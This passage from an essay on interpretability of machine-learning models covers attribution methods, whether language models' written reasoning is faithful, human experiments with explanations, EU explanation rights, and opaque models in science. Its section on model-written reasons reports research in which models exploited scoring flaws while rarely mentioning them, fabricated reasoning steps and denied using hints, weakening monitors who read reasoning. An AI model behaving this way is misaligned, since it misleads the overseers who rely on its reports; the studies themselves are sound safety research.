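The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often real models are like A and B. According to their poster, Bilodeau and colleagues also found the problem in neural networks trained on real data. Attributions are still useful for some purposes. If the borrower wants to know how her risk compares with the average, SHAP reports that correctly. For a linear model, the scores also show the effect of a change. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it is not complete. LRP's scores add up to the output, but they depend on how a network computes its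 function. LRP therefore does not clearly meet the theorem's linearity condition, though that is no reason to trust it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model repeatedly. Running the two loan models with a debt of $2,000 answers the borrower's question immediately. This approach requires much more computation when the question involves many features changing together. The theorem also does not rule out using attributions to suggest experiments, as in the horse case, where the conclusion depended on the edited pictures.

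### Reasons that language models give

A language model can also generate a written explanation of its own output. Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before giving an answer, and these steps look like a direct report of how the model reached it.

To test it, researchers ask a question twice, once with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the answer changes to D only when the hint is present, the hint probably made the difference, and one can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance. James Chua and Owain Evans ran a similar test in the same year:

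| Model | Study | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues, average over hints | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chen and colleagues, average over hints | 39% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3, not a reasoning model | Chua and Evans, professor's opinion | 7% |

DeepSeek R1's two rates differ widely, so the rate depends on the hints, the questions and what counts as a mention, as well as on the model. Chua and Evans concluded that training models to reason had made them considerably more faithful. Chen and colleagues were less hopeful. When they gave a model more training that rewarded only correct answers, its rate rose at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let the models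 earn points without solving the task. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. All of these models are well over a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Written reasoning that omits the hint is incomplete, but every step in it might still have contributed to the answer. The hint may have led the model to reconsider option D and find a good argument for it, in which case the argument is part of the true explanation. No explanation mentions every cause, but a reader would want to know about this one.

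An explanation is fabricated when it describes a step that did not take place or did not do what the explanation claims. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing this when they traced its internal features. They asked it for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model, which could not compute the cosine, wrote that it was about 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. Its features showed that it had started with the suggested 4 and worked backwards to find a cosine that would fit. For simple sums like 36 + 59, the model said that it had added the digits and carried the 1, as schools teach, but its features had computed the answer differently.

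The difference matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. If models only omit reasons, a monitor who finds a suspicious one can believe it, although finding none proves little. If they also fabricate reasons, the ones a monitor finds may be false too. William Walden reported in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) that reasoning models denied using hints when asked directly, even though experiments showed that they had used them. The denials were false, but such an experiment cannot establish the intention to deceive that "lie" suggests.

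Hints are artificial, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another and then asked the reverse question. Some models consistently answered "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time. The researchers estimated that this kind of rationalisation affected 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The hint test, in which the same Claude model scored 25 per cent, measures something different, since a model may seldom contradict itself and still fail to mention a hint when it uses one.

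Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into words instead of asking the model. A natural language autoencoder does this, and its developers score each description by how well the original activity can be reconstructed from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares a successful reconstruction to one of Clever Hans's correct answers, because the reconstruction shows that the description contains the right information but not how the model produced its output. For example, a description that mentions Paris may be accurate whether the model remembered the city or copied it from the prompt.

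### What to check an explanation against

There is no known correct explanation of a large network to check others against. Pixel-flipping doesn't need one, but the network may do badly on the altered images because they differ from its training images. Sara Hooker and colleagues (2018) therefore retrained it on such images after each removal. Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation then did worse than random scores. But retraining produces a different network. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first, so an explanation that gives all the credit to the first is correct. When that feature is removed, the retrained network uses the second, accuracy doesn't fall, and the correct explanation gets a bad score.

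Researchers can also build a network when they want to know in advance what it relies on. Yona and Greenfeld did this with the espresso and the baboon. The baboon gave no information about the label, so using it would not have helped a network predict the label. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that decided about real people purely by a sensitive feature such as race. Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use don't resemble any real person. The classifier detected these and used a harmless feature for them instead. Both methods then often reported the harmless feature as the most important one, which would have led an auditor who relied on them to clear a discriminatory model.

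Planted shortcuts also allow a fairer test of the claim that heatmaps can find a Clever Hans effect. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on artefacts such as a tag, a stripe or a blurred background. The explanation methods they tried were ineffective when the user did not know in advance what to look for, particularly if the artefact was hard to see, like the blur. Some methods also indicated a shortcut in networks that had none. The published Clever Hans cases are therefore biased towards shortcuts that people recognise at once, such as a tag or a logo, and exclude any that everyone missed.

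Even in a model simple enough to write down, it can be unclear what the correct explanation is. Suppose a sensor measures a signal $s$ plus noise $n$, and a second sensor measures only the noise:

- $x_1 = s + n$
- $x_2 = n$
- $f = x_1 - x_2 = s$

The second sensor, $x_2$, carries no information about the signal, but the model needs it to cancel the noise. An explanation of what the model uses should therefore include $x_2$. However, a high score for $x_2$ would mislead a scientist who wants to know where in the brain a signal occurs. Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues (2018) criticized several attribution methods, including LRP, for giving incorrect explanations of linear models with noisy inputs of this kind. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the explanation is supposed to show what the model uses or where the signal occurs.

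Failure on a network with a known answer is strong evidence against a method, because the task is easier than those it would face in practice. Success is weaker evidence in its favor, since a planted shortcut is usually cleaner than anything a large network learns by itself.

Interventions on the actual model avoid that problem and don't need a complete explanation for comparison. They test one claim at a time, such as the claim that the tag makes the classifier output "horse". Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari showed that the tag could produce that output, but not how much it contributed for any particular horse picture, which might also have contained a rider and a hurdle.

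## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can be faithful to a network and still be useless to the person who receives it. A full list of the network's weights leaves nothing out, but no doctor could use it to decide whether to accept a diagnosis. An applicant may also clearly understand an explanation of why she was turned down, even though it is false. Researchers therefore have to measure usefulness separately from faithfulness, usually by running experiments on people.

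### Three kinds of evaluation

The standard scheme for these tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers mostly relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three kinds of evaluation.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do their real work or part of it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without explanations while researchers count the doctors' errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also testing how much explanations written by people help with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence, but experts' time is expensive.

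In *human-grounded* evaluation, lay people do a simplified task. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Researchers can also ask people which of two explanations is better, although people may prefer one that misleads them.

In *functionally grounded* evaluation, researchers measure a stand-in for usefulness, such as the number of rules in a list, without testing explanations on people. Samek and colleagues, for example, judged the readability of heatmaps by their file size. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

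An explanation method that does well in a simple test may not do well in a hospital. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in the cells. Such a table could show which simple tests predict real usefulness, but every cell would need its own experiment.

### Predicting what the model will do

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested forward simulation with 335 people recruited online. Participants saw five features of a case, such as a wine's alcohol and pH, and guessed which of two labels a model had given it. One group saw no explanations, another saw bars showing how important each feature was, and a third saw attribution scores from LIME or SHAP, which also showed the label each feature counted towards.

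People who could see the attribution scores predicted the model's answers better than people without explanations. However, the scores roughly add up to the model's answer, so anyone can predict it by adding them up, without knowing how the model treats alcohol. The participants appeared to do this, except for those who seemed to be guessing.

The results without the bars are better evidence of learning. People who had practised with either kind of explanation still predicted the model's output better than people who had never seen one. But the study excluded 165 people, a third of the total, who failed questions about the display, so its results overstate how well an ordinary group of users would do.

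Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations in words. GPT-4 answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer, and 28 volunteers predicted its answer to a related question. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some participants abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive detail. One read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and took this as a clue to what the model would say about police officers.

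Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. A researcher who tested the explanations only on these two models would have greatly overestimated how much they help people. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a language model standing in for a person can also bypass the explanation.

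A bad explanation can be worse than none. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), some participants saw heatmaps that marked the visually striking parts of an image and had nothing to do with the classifier. They predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw no heatmap. Guided backpropagation may carry the same risk, since its heatmaps hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights.

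### Deciding with the model's help

Most users want to make good decisions, and predicting the model's output is at best a step towards that. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments in which people had to choose the right answer. Haag measured effects in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

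People who received AI advice with an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, presumably in large part because of the advice itself. Those who received an explanation with the advice did only 0.09 standard deviations better than those who received the advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 is less than one extra correct answer in 100.

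Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and explanations by example.

Experts doing their own jobs might benefit more. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) criticises earlier comparisons for using unrealistic tasks, non-experts, or designs that could not isolate the effect of the explanation. It reports that experts in its own experiments performed better with explanations.

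Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. The doctors first saw each image with an AI diagnosis, and later saw it again with a diagnosis, a description of the features that supported it, and the relevant regions marked. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and moles counted equally, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent; 34 doctors improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Since the explanations always came in the second round, part of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. Because of such effects, Haag left out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support.

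*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to separate groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without help and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis.

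The reasoning may not have caused the whole difference, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right about 16 of the 20 patients, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom every version of the advice was equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that comparison drops some of the cases where the advice mattered most, and a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that step-by-step output helped the radiologists, but weaker evidence that reading the explanation helped them.

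Reviews of the medical literature can sound more positive because they often count the effects of the AI's advice and its explanations together. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better diagnostic performance in 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions. In one of them, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included heatmaps, a gain that includes the effect of the advice. The review also found that explanations increased doctors' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, but more trust helps patients only if doctors trust the AI when it is right.

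### Overreliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) calls it overreliance when people accept an AI system's wrong output or leave it a decision it should not make. Even experts are prone to it. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would find the product credible. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

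An explanation can increase overreliance and still improve the average result. Suppose an AI system gives a doctor yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. These invented figures compare two kinds of explanation:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation she can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice she accepts (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 76 |
| Wrong advice she rejects (of 20) | 10 | 4 | 10 |
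| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 80 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises her score from 70 to 80, but she catches fewer of the system's errors and does no better than the system would alone. To find out whether an explanation makes people rely on a system appropriately, researchers must count responses to right and wrong advice separately.

Spitzer and colleagues measured how often radiologists followed GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong. Those who saw only the diagnosis followed it in 25 to 31 per cent of cases, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong. With step-by-step reasoning the figure was 30 per cent, so there is little sign that the reasoning helped radiologists reject wrong diagnoses, although Spitzer and colleagues say it did. Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. This is surprising,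 because doctors compare possible diagnoses partly to avoid settling on one too early. The comparison between formats is rough because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that explanations could make it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes.

Explanations are more likely to reduce overreliance if they contain something the user can check. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has a certain feature, and sees where it is supposed to be, can look for it. A list of importance scores gives her less to compare with the image. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments that fit this idea. Causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was unreliable, and people questioned its decision more often when a visual explanation conflicted with a written one. Explanations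 that were too complex or did not make uncertainty clear sometimes misled people.

Working conditions can also affect whether explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations improved clinicians' overall ability to accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. But the paper also reports overreliance in studies where people found the explanations very reassuring or had little time.

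Some remedies do not depend on explaining the model. Designers can ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, show them how certain the model is, or give them feedback afterwards on whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports that only 10 of 74 earlier studies included conditions with this feedback, and none tested its effect by varying it. Without feedback, participants had little chance to learn when to distrust the system. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the best kind of support depends on the task.

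### What a refused applicant can do with an explanation

A doctor can reject an AI system's advice, but a loan applicant has to live with the lender's decision or try to change it. A counterfactual explanation gives her a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with 5,000 more income you would have been approved". One way to find such a change is to look for the smallest one that works:

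$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t$$

Here $x$ is the actual application, $x'$ is a changed version, $f$ is the model's score, $t$ is the pass mark, and $d$ measures the size of the change.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by doubling their income and subtracting their debts, both in thousands of euros, and the pass mark is 60. An applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €10,000 scores 50. She would pass with €5,000 more income, with no debts, or with €3,000 more income and €4,000 less debt. The lender can confirm all three statements by running the model again, even if the model is a deep network that nobody can interpret.

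*Recourse* is the ability to change a decision through one's own actions. If $d$ adds up the changes in euros, the lender will tell this applicant to earn €5,000 more. But if she has savings and no prospect of a pay rise, paying off her debts would be much easier. The lender should therefore offer several options, or ask what she is able to change.

Changing one input in real life may change others. Suppose the model also gives points for years with the same employer. If the applicant changes jobs to earn €5,000 more, she loses those points and may be refused again. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies. A counterfactual only describes what would have happened to the original application, unless the lender promises to honour it.

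It also doesn't show that the decision was fair. Suppose the lender also lowers her score from 50 to 40 because of her postcode, so that she needs €10,000 more income instead of €5,000. The lender could truthfully tell her that €10,000 more would have got her the loan, and not mention the postcode. To challenge the refusal, she needs to know which data the lender used, how it used them, and whom to complain to. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a British classification that treats information about responsibility, data and fairness as separate kinds of explanation from the rationale for a decision.

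### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice extended this right in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. An automated credit score now counts as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract with someone.

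The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

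The court said it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Handing over only an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not concise and intelligible. So even if Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher are right that a complete list of weights explains an output, sending the customer that list would not satisfy the law. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a clear but unfaithful explanation. If the company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

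Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. A person can ask the organisation using the system for an explanation if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right can also cover decisions that are not fully automated, such as a bank employee's decision after considering a credit score. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

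It is less clear when this right takes effect. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, and the original list of exceptions in Article 113 did not include Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendment leaves the dates of obligations it does not specifically address unchanged. On that reading, Article 86 already applies. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the rules for this group of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that its system does not legally count as high-risk, and so is not subject to Article 86, until that date. For now, an applicant refused by an automated system has a safer claim under the GDPR.

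### Do explanations have to fit roles?

If Zednik is right that explanations should suit the roles of the people who ask for them, people in different roles should benefit from different explanations. To test this directly, researchers would have to give each kind of explanation to people in each role and see whether the best one differed by role. None of the experiments above did this. Haag found that the type of explanation made no significant difference, but his participants all had much the same role, choosing an answer with the AI's help.

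People in the same role also responded differently to explanations. Twenty of the 76 dermatologists did worse with explanations, while others improved. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, some people who saw importance scores added up the features' likely influences, and others compared the case with earlier ones. Between 22 and 35 per cent, depending on the dataset, apparently ignored the scores. A designer could not have predicted from these people's roles alone who would benefit.

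Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that other factors might matter, including how much time people have, how experienced they are, and whether they need to understand one decision or a general pattern. They say that someone preventing medical errors at the bedside and someone checking social media posts might need similar explanations, because both have to judge a single case quickly. This is also a hypothesis, but it could be tested more cheaply with lay people doing simplified tasks.

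The law protects loan applicants' right to an explanation more explicitly than anyone else's, but these experiments measured how well people predicted models' outputs or made decisions with the models. None followed refused applicants to see whether those who received a counterfactual explanation were more likely to get a loan later or to overturn an unfair decision.

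## Whether opaque models can give scientific understanding

Scientists usually use a model to learn about something else, such as why people develop schizophrenia, whereas someone refused a loan wants to know about the lender's model itself. Scientists may therefore not need to understand the model, just as a biologist can learn about cells through a microscope without knowing much optics. The analogy is imperfect because a microscope lets the biologist see the cell, while a network may give only a prediction.

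### Sullivan on link uncertainty

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the usual obstacle to scientists understanding a phenomenon through a model is *link uncertainty*, too little evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity.

Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he ran with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin represent people of two races, and empty squares represent vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, so a coin with eight neighbours stays if at least three are like it. Once no coin has to move, the board is segregated, even though the rule lets coins stay where most of their neighbours are of the other kind.

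Schelling's model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism, so it gives a *how-possibly* explanation. A *how-actually* explanation also needs evidence that such preferences drive real people's moves. Studies in the early 1990s supplied some of this evidence without anyone having to learn more about how the model itself worked, and Sullivan thinks the model could explain real segregation only after that.

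Many details of a model make no difference to what scientists learn from it. A climate model may need factorials, such as 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and a program can compute them in several ways. Climate scientists don't need to know which one their program uses. Sullivan admits that someone who knew only a model's inputs and outputs would usually gain little understanding from it. But researchers also know how they trained and tested a deep network, and heatmaps give them a rough idea of what it responds to, which she thinks is enough for them to gain understanding from it.

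She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so she thinks this network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 people and predicts 78 medical problems. It did well on schizophrenia but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected the reason was that doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to distinguish one patient from another. The network was apparently tracking both disease and doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan thinks the network offers hypotheses about disease, but not yet explanations.

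The third network predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91 per cent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

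The comparison shows that evidence for the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless. The models compared are all opaque, and opacity may still limit the understanding gained from the one with the best evidence. Even in the melanoma case, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Doctors know that melanomas have a certain appearance, but this doesn't establish that the network uses it. If doctors tended to photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, the network could have learned to detect rulers.

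### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Räz and Beisbart agree that a model needs a well-supported link to its target, but they argue that scientists also need a better understanding of the networks themselves.

They find the comparison with factorials weak. One line of mathematics defines the factorial of every whole number, so scientists know what the program computes even if they don't know how it does so. For handwritten digits, nobody can state a rule that assigns the right digit to each of the about $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels. The function a trained network computes is also too complicated to state. Schelling, by contrast, chose his own rule and could reason about its effects.

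They also ask how much understanding Sullivan's examples provide. Deep Patient shows that one model can predict many diseases from records, which is a fact about prediction rather than disease. If understanding only requires useful hints and correlations, networks contribute to it, and few people would disagree. But accurate prediction is not enough if understanding requires knowing why something happens.

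Researchers don't fully know why networks predict well. Networks can memorise shuffled labels, so they could presumably memorise the correct ones too, and would then fail on new images. Yet networks trained on correct labels often do well on new images, and in 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that existing theory could not explain why. Räz and Beisbart infer that some networks may be right for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia models were about asthma.

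They hope for theorems that guarantee good performance even in the worst case, since a network with that guarantee probably wouldn't rely on accidental patterns. The pneumonia case suggests that such a guarantee would not be enough, because the misleading pattern would also have held for new patients at the same hospitals.

Sullivan could reply that a network that relies on the wrong features is just a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network combines, and how, amounts to understanding the network, so the two problems are not separate. Knoks and Raleigh make the stronger claim that researchers can't even begin to reduce link uncertainty for a trained network until they know what its internal parts represent. Schelling, by contrast, labelled the parts of his model from the start, so others knew what evidence to look for.

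That claim is too strong for simple classifications. A biopsy can confirm that a mole is cancerous, and enough biopsies can show that the network's answers are reliable, whatever its parts represent. But the claim seems right if scientists want to learn from the network *why* those moles are cancerous. Sullivan's later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), gives transparency a larger role, arguing that when a mistaken conclusion could do more harm, scientists need both better evidence for the link and more transparency about the model's inferences.

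### Discoveries that nobody can describe

Boge thinks networks limit understanding in a way that computer simulations do not, because scientists may not know what a network has learned. To build a simulation, scientists start by describing the phenomenon they want to simulate, so the terms in their equations have a meaning. In the equation for a pendulum that gradually slows down, one number stands for the damping and another for the frequency. The weights of a network have no such meaning, and scientists have given meanings only to its inputs and outputs.

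Some older formulas also predict without explaining. Boge mentions the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths $\lambda$ of the light that hydrogen emits:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{n_1^2} - \frac{1}{n_2^2}\right)$$

Here $R$ is a constant, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are whole numbers. Setting them to 2 and 3 gives a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, which is red light. The formula doesn't explain why hydrogen emits this light; that explanation came later, with Niels Bohr's model of the atom. But physicists could read the formula, so they knew exactly which pattern needed explaining, whereas a network may have found a pattern that nobody can write down.

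Particle physicists avoid the problem by supplying the concepts themselves. They train a network on collisions labelled "signal" or "background", where a signal is a collision that looks as if it produced the particle they are searching for. If the network then finds unexpectedly many signals in real data, they can interpret the result because they decided beforehand what a signal was. When a network groups unlabelled data and one group turns out to be something new, nobody has a concept for it yet. Boge expects such cases to create an unprecedented gap between discovery and explanation.

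Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain before they could explain how. Scientists who use an opaque network may be unable to explain a discovery or even state what it is. How often this will happen is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how well interpretability methods work.

### Hypotheses and conclusions

Eamon Duede thinks many scientists avoid these problems by using a network only to find hypotheses, which they then justify by other means. His best example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues suspected that a knot's geometry was connected to an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, which suggested that the two were connected.

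The gradients showed that three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians used these to construct a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found counterexamples, revised the guess and proved it. The proof does not mention the network, so the network's opacity cannot weaken it. One might object that the gradients made the network a little less opaque. Duede replies that the mathematicians could have found the same three measurements, more slowly, by trying different combinations of inputs.

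Duede accepts that opacity matters when scientists treat a network's output as a finding in its own right. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, since a proof settles the question. Astronomers who use machine learning to produce an image have no such proof, and the image may itself be the finding.

### Imaging black holes

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder consider when astronomers can trust opaque methods. They start with an easy case, a search for asteroid trails in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers marked 1,488 trails, and a network trained on these examples reported 2,487 possible new ones. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of these and could reject the rest without knowing why the network had picked them. But this check would not have revealed trails that the network missed.

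Black holes are harder to image. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to get the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth. But the telescopes sample only a small part of the information in the radio waves, so many different images fit the data, and software has to fill the gaps with assumptions. Suppose the data showed only that two neighbouring points had a total brightness of 10. A program that favours smooth images would assign them 5 each, while one that favours compact sources might assign them 10 and 0.

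For the 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87, astronomers used several programs with different assumptions. They trusted the ring because the results agreed on it, but not the positions of the bright spots on the ring, which varied with the program and its settings. None of these programs used machine learning, but astronomers are now considering it because the analysis is so slow. An image from observations made in 2018 appeared only in 2024.

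Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for relying on an opaque method:

1. Its training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test it where they already have results from other methods.
4. In unexplored territory, its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for repeated observations of a familiar black hole at the same resolution, and the fourth is for new kinds of observation.

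An example from cosmology shows how training data can be too narrow. Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a network to use one galaxy from a simulated universe to estimate how much matter that universe contained. The network was accurate to within 10 per cent, but it failed on galaxies from a different family of simulations. It was hard to say why, because nobody knew what the network had learned. Checks from outside the network can expose such a failure, but repairing it may require looking inside.

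α-DPI, a deep learning method for studying black holes, estimates features such as the diameter of the ring. Nobody can follow all of its calculations, but its developers compared its estimates with those of established programs. Part of the method also checks whether its proposals fit the telescope data.

Another method, PRIMO, which uses machine learning but not a deep network, produced an image of M87's black hole that was twice as sharp as the original. It learned typical patterns from 30,720 simulated images and used them to fill the gaps in the real data. Some of the detail is finer than the telescopes can resolve. That detail depends on the simulations being right, and no independent method can yet confirm it. PRIMO's developers also used an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same data, so any agreement with the 2019 image is weaker evidence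 than agreement from a fully independent method would be.

The simulations of hot gas around a black hole are the most worrying black boxes in the field. Astronomers compared them with 11 observed properties of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and none matched all 11. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test in longer runs. The astronomers can't tell whether the physics is incomplete, a measurement is wrong or the numerical methods are at fault.

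| | Independent check | What remained opaque or unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 image of M87's black hole | Several programs with different assumptions | Positions of the bright spots |
| α-DPI | Estimates from established programs | How the network reaches its estimates |
| PRIMO | Reconstruction of known simulated images | Detail finer than the telescopes can resolve |
| Simulations of Sagittarius A* | 11 observed properties | Which assumption causes the mismatch |

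Doboszewski and Elder conclude that imaging methods do not have to be interpretable if astronomers can establish their reliability in this way. That supports Sullivan's view that evidence from outside a model can make up for its opacity. But this evidence establishes only that there is a ring, not why it looks as it does. Astronomers need the simulations to explain the ring's appearance, and the simulations' opacity does limit their understanding. Sullivan could call the mismatch link uncertainty, but astronomers can't remove it without finding out which part of the work is at fault, and the fault may be inside the simulations. Räz and Beisbart make a similar point about networks.

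### Prediction and understanding in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also use deep networks as models of the brain. Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that this forces them to choose between accurate prediction and understanding. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published a fairly simple formula for estimating arm movements from activity in the brain's motor cortex. A network from 2012 makes more accurate estimates but is opaque. Chirimuuta thinks that even if scientists could write out the network's equations, there would be too many terms for anyone to understand them intuitively.

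In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner reply that a model that is hard to understand can still teach scientists more about the brain than an easy one. They imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model includes all five, but she leaves one out when she uses it and makes mistakes with the others.

Some invented numbers show who does better. Suppose the true value is

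$$y = 0.8f_1 + 0.9f_2 + 0.7f_3 + 0.2f_4 + 0.1f_5$$

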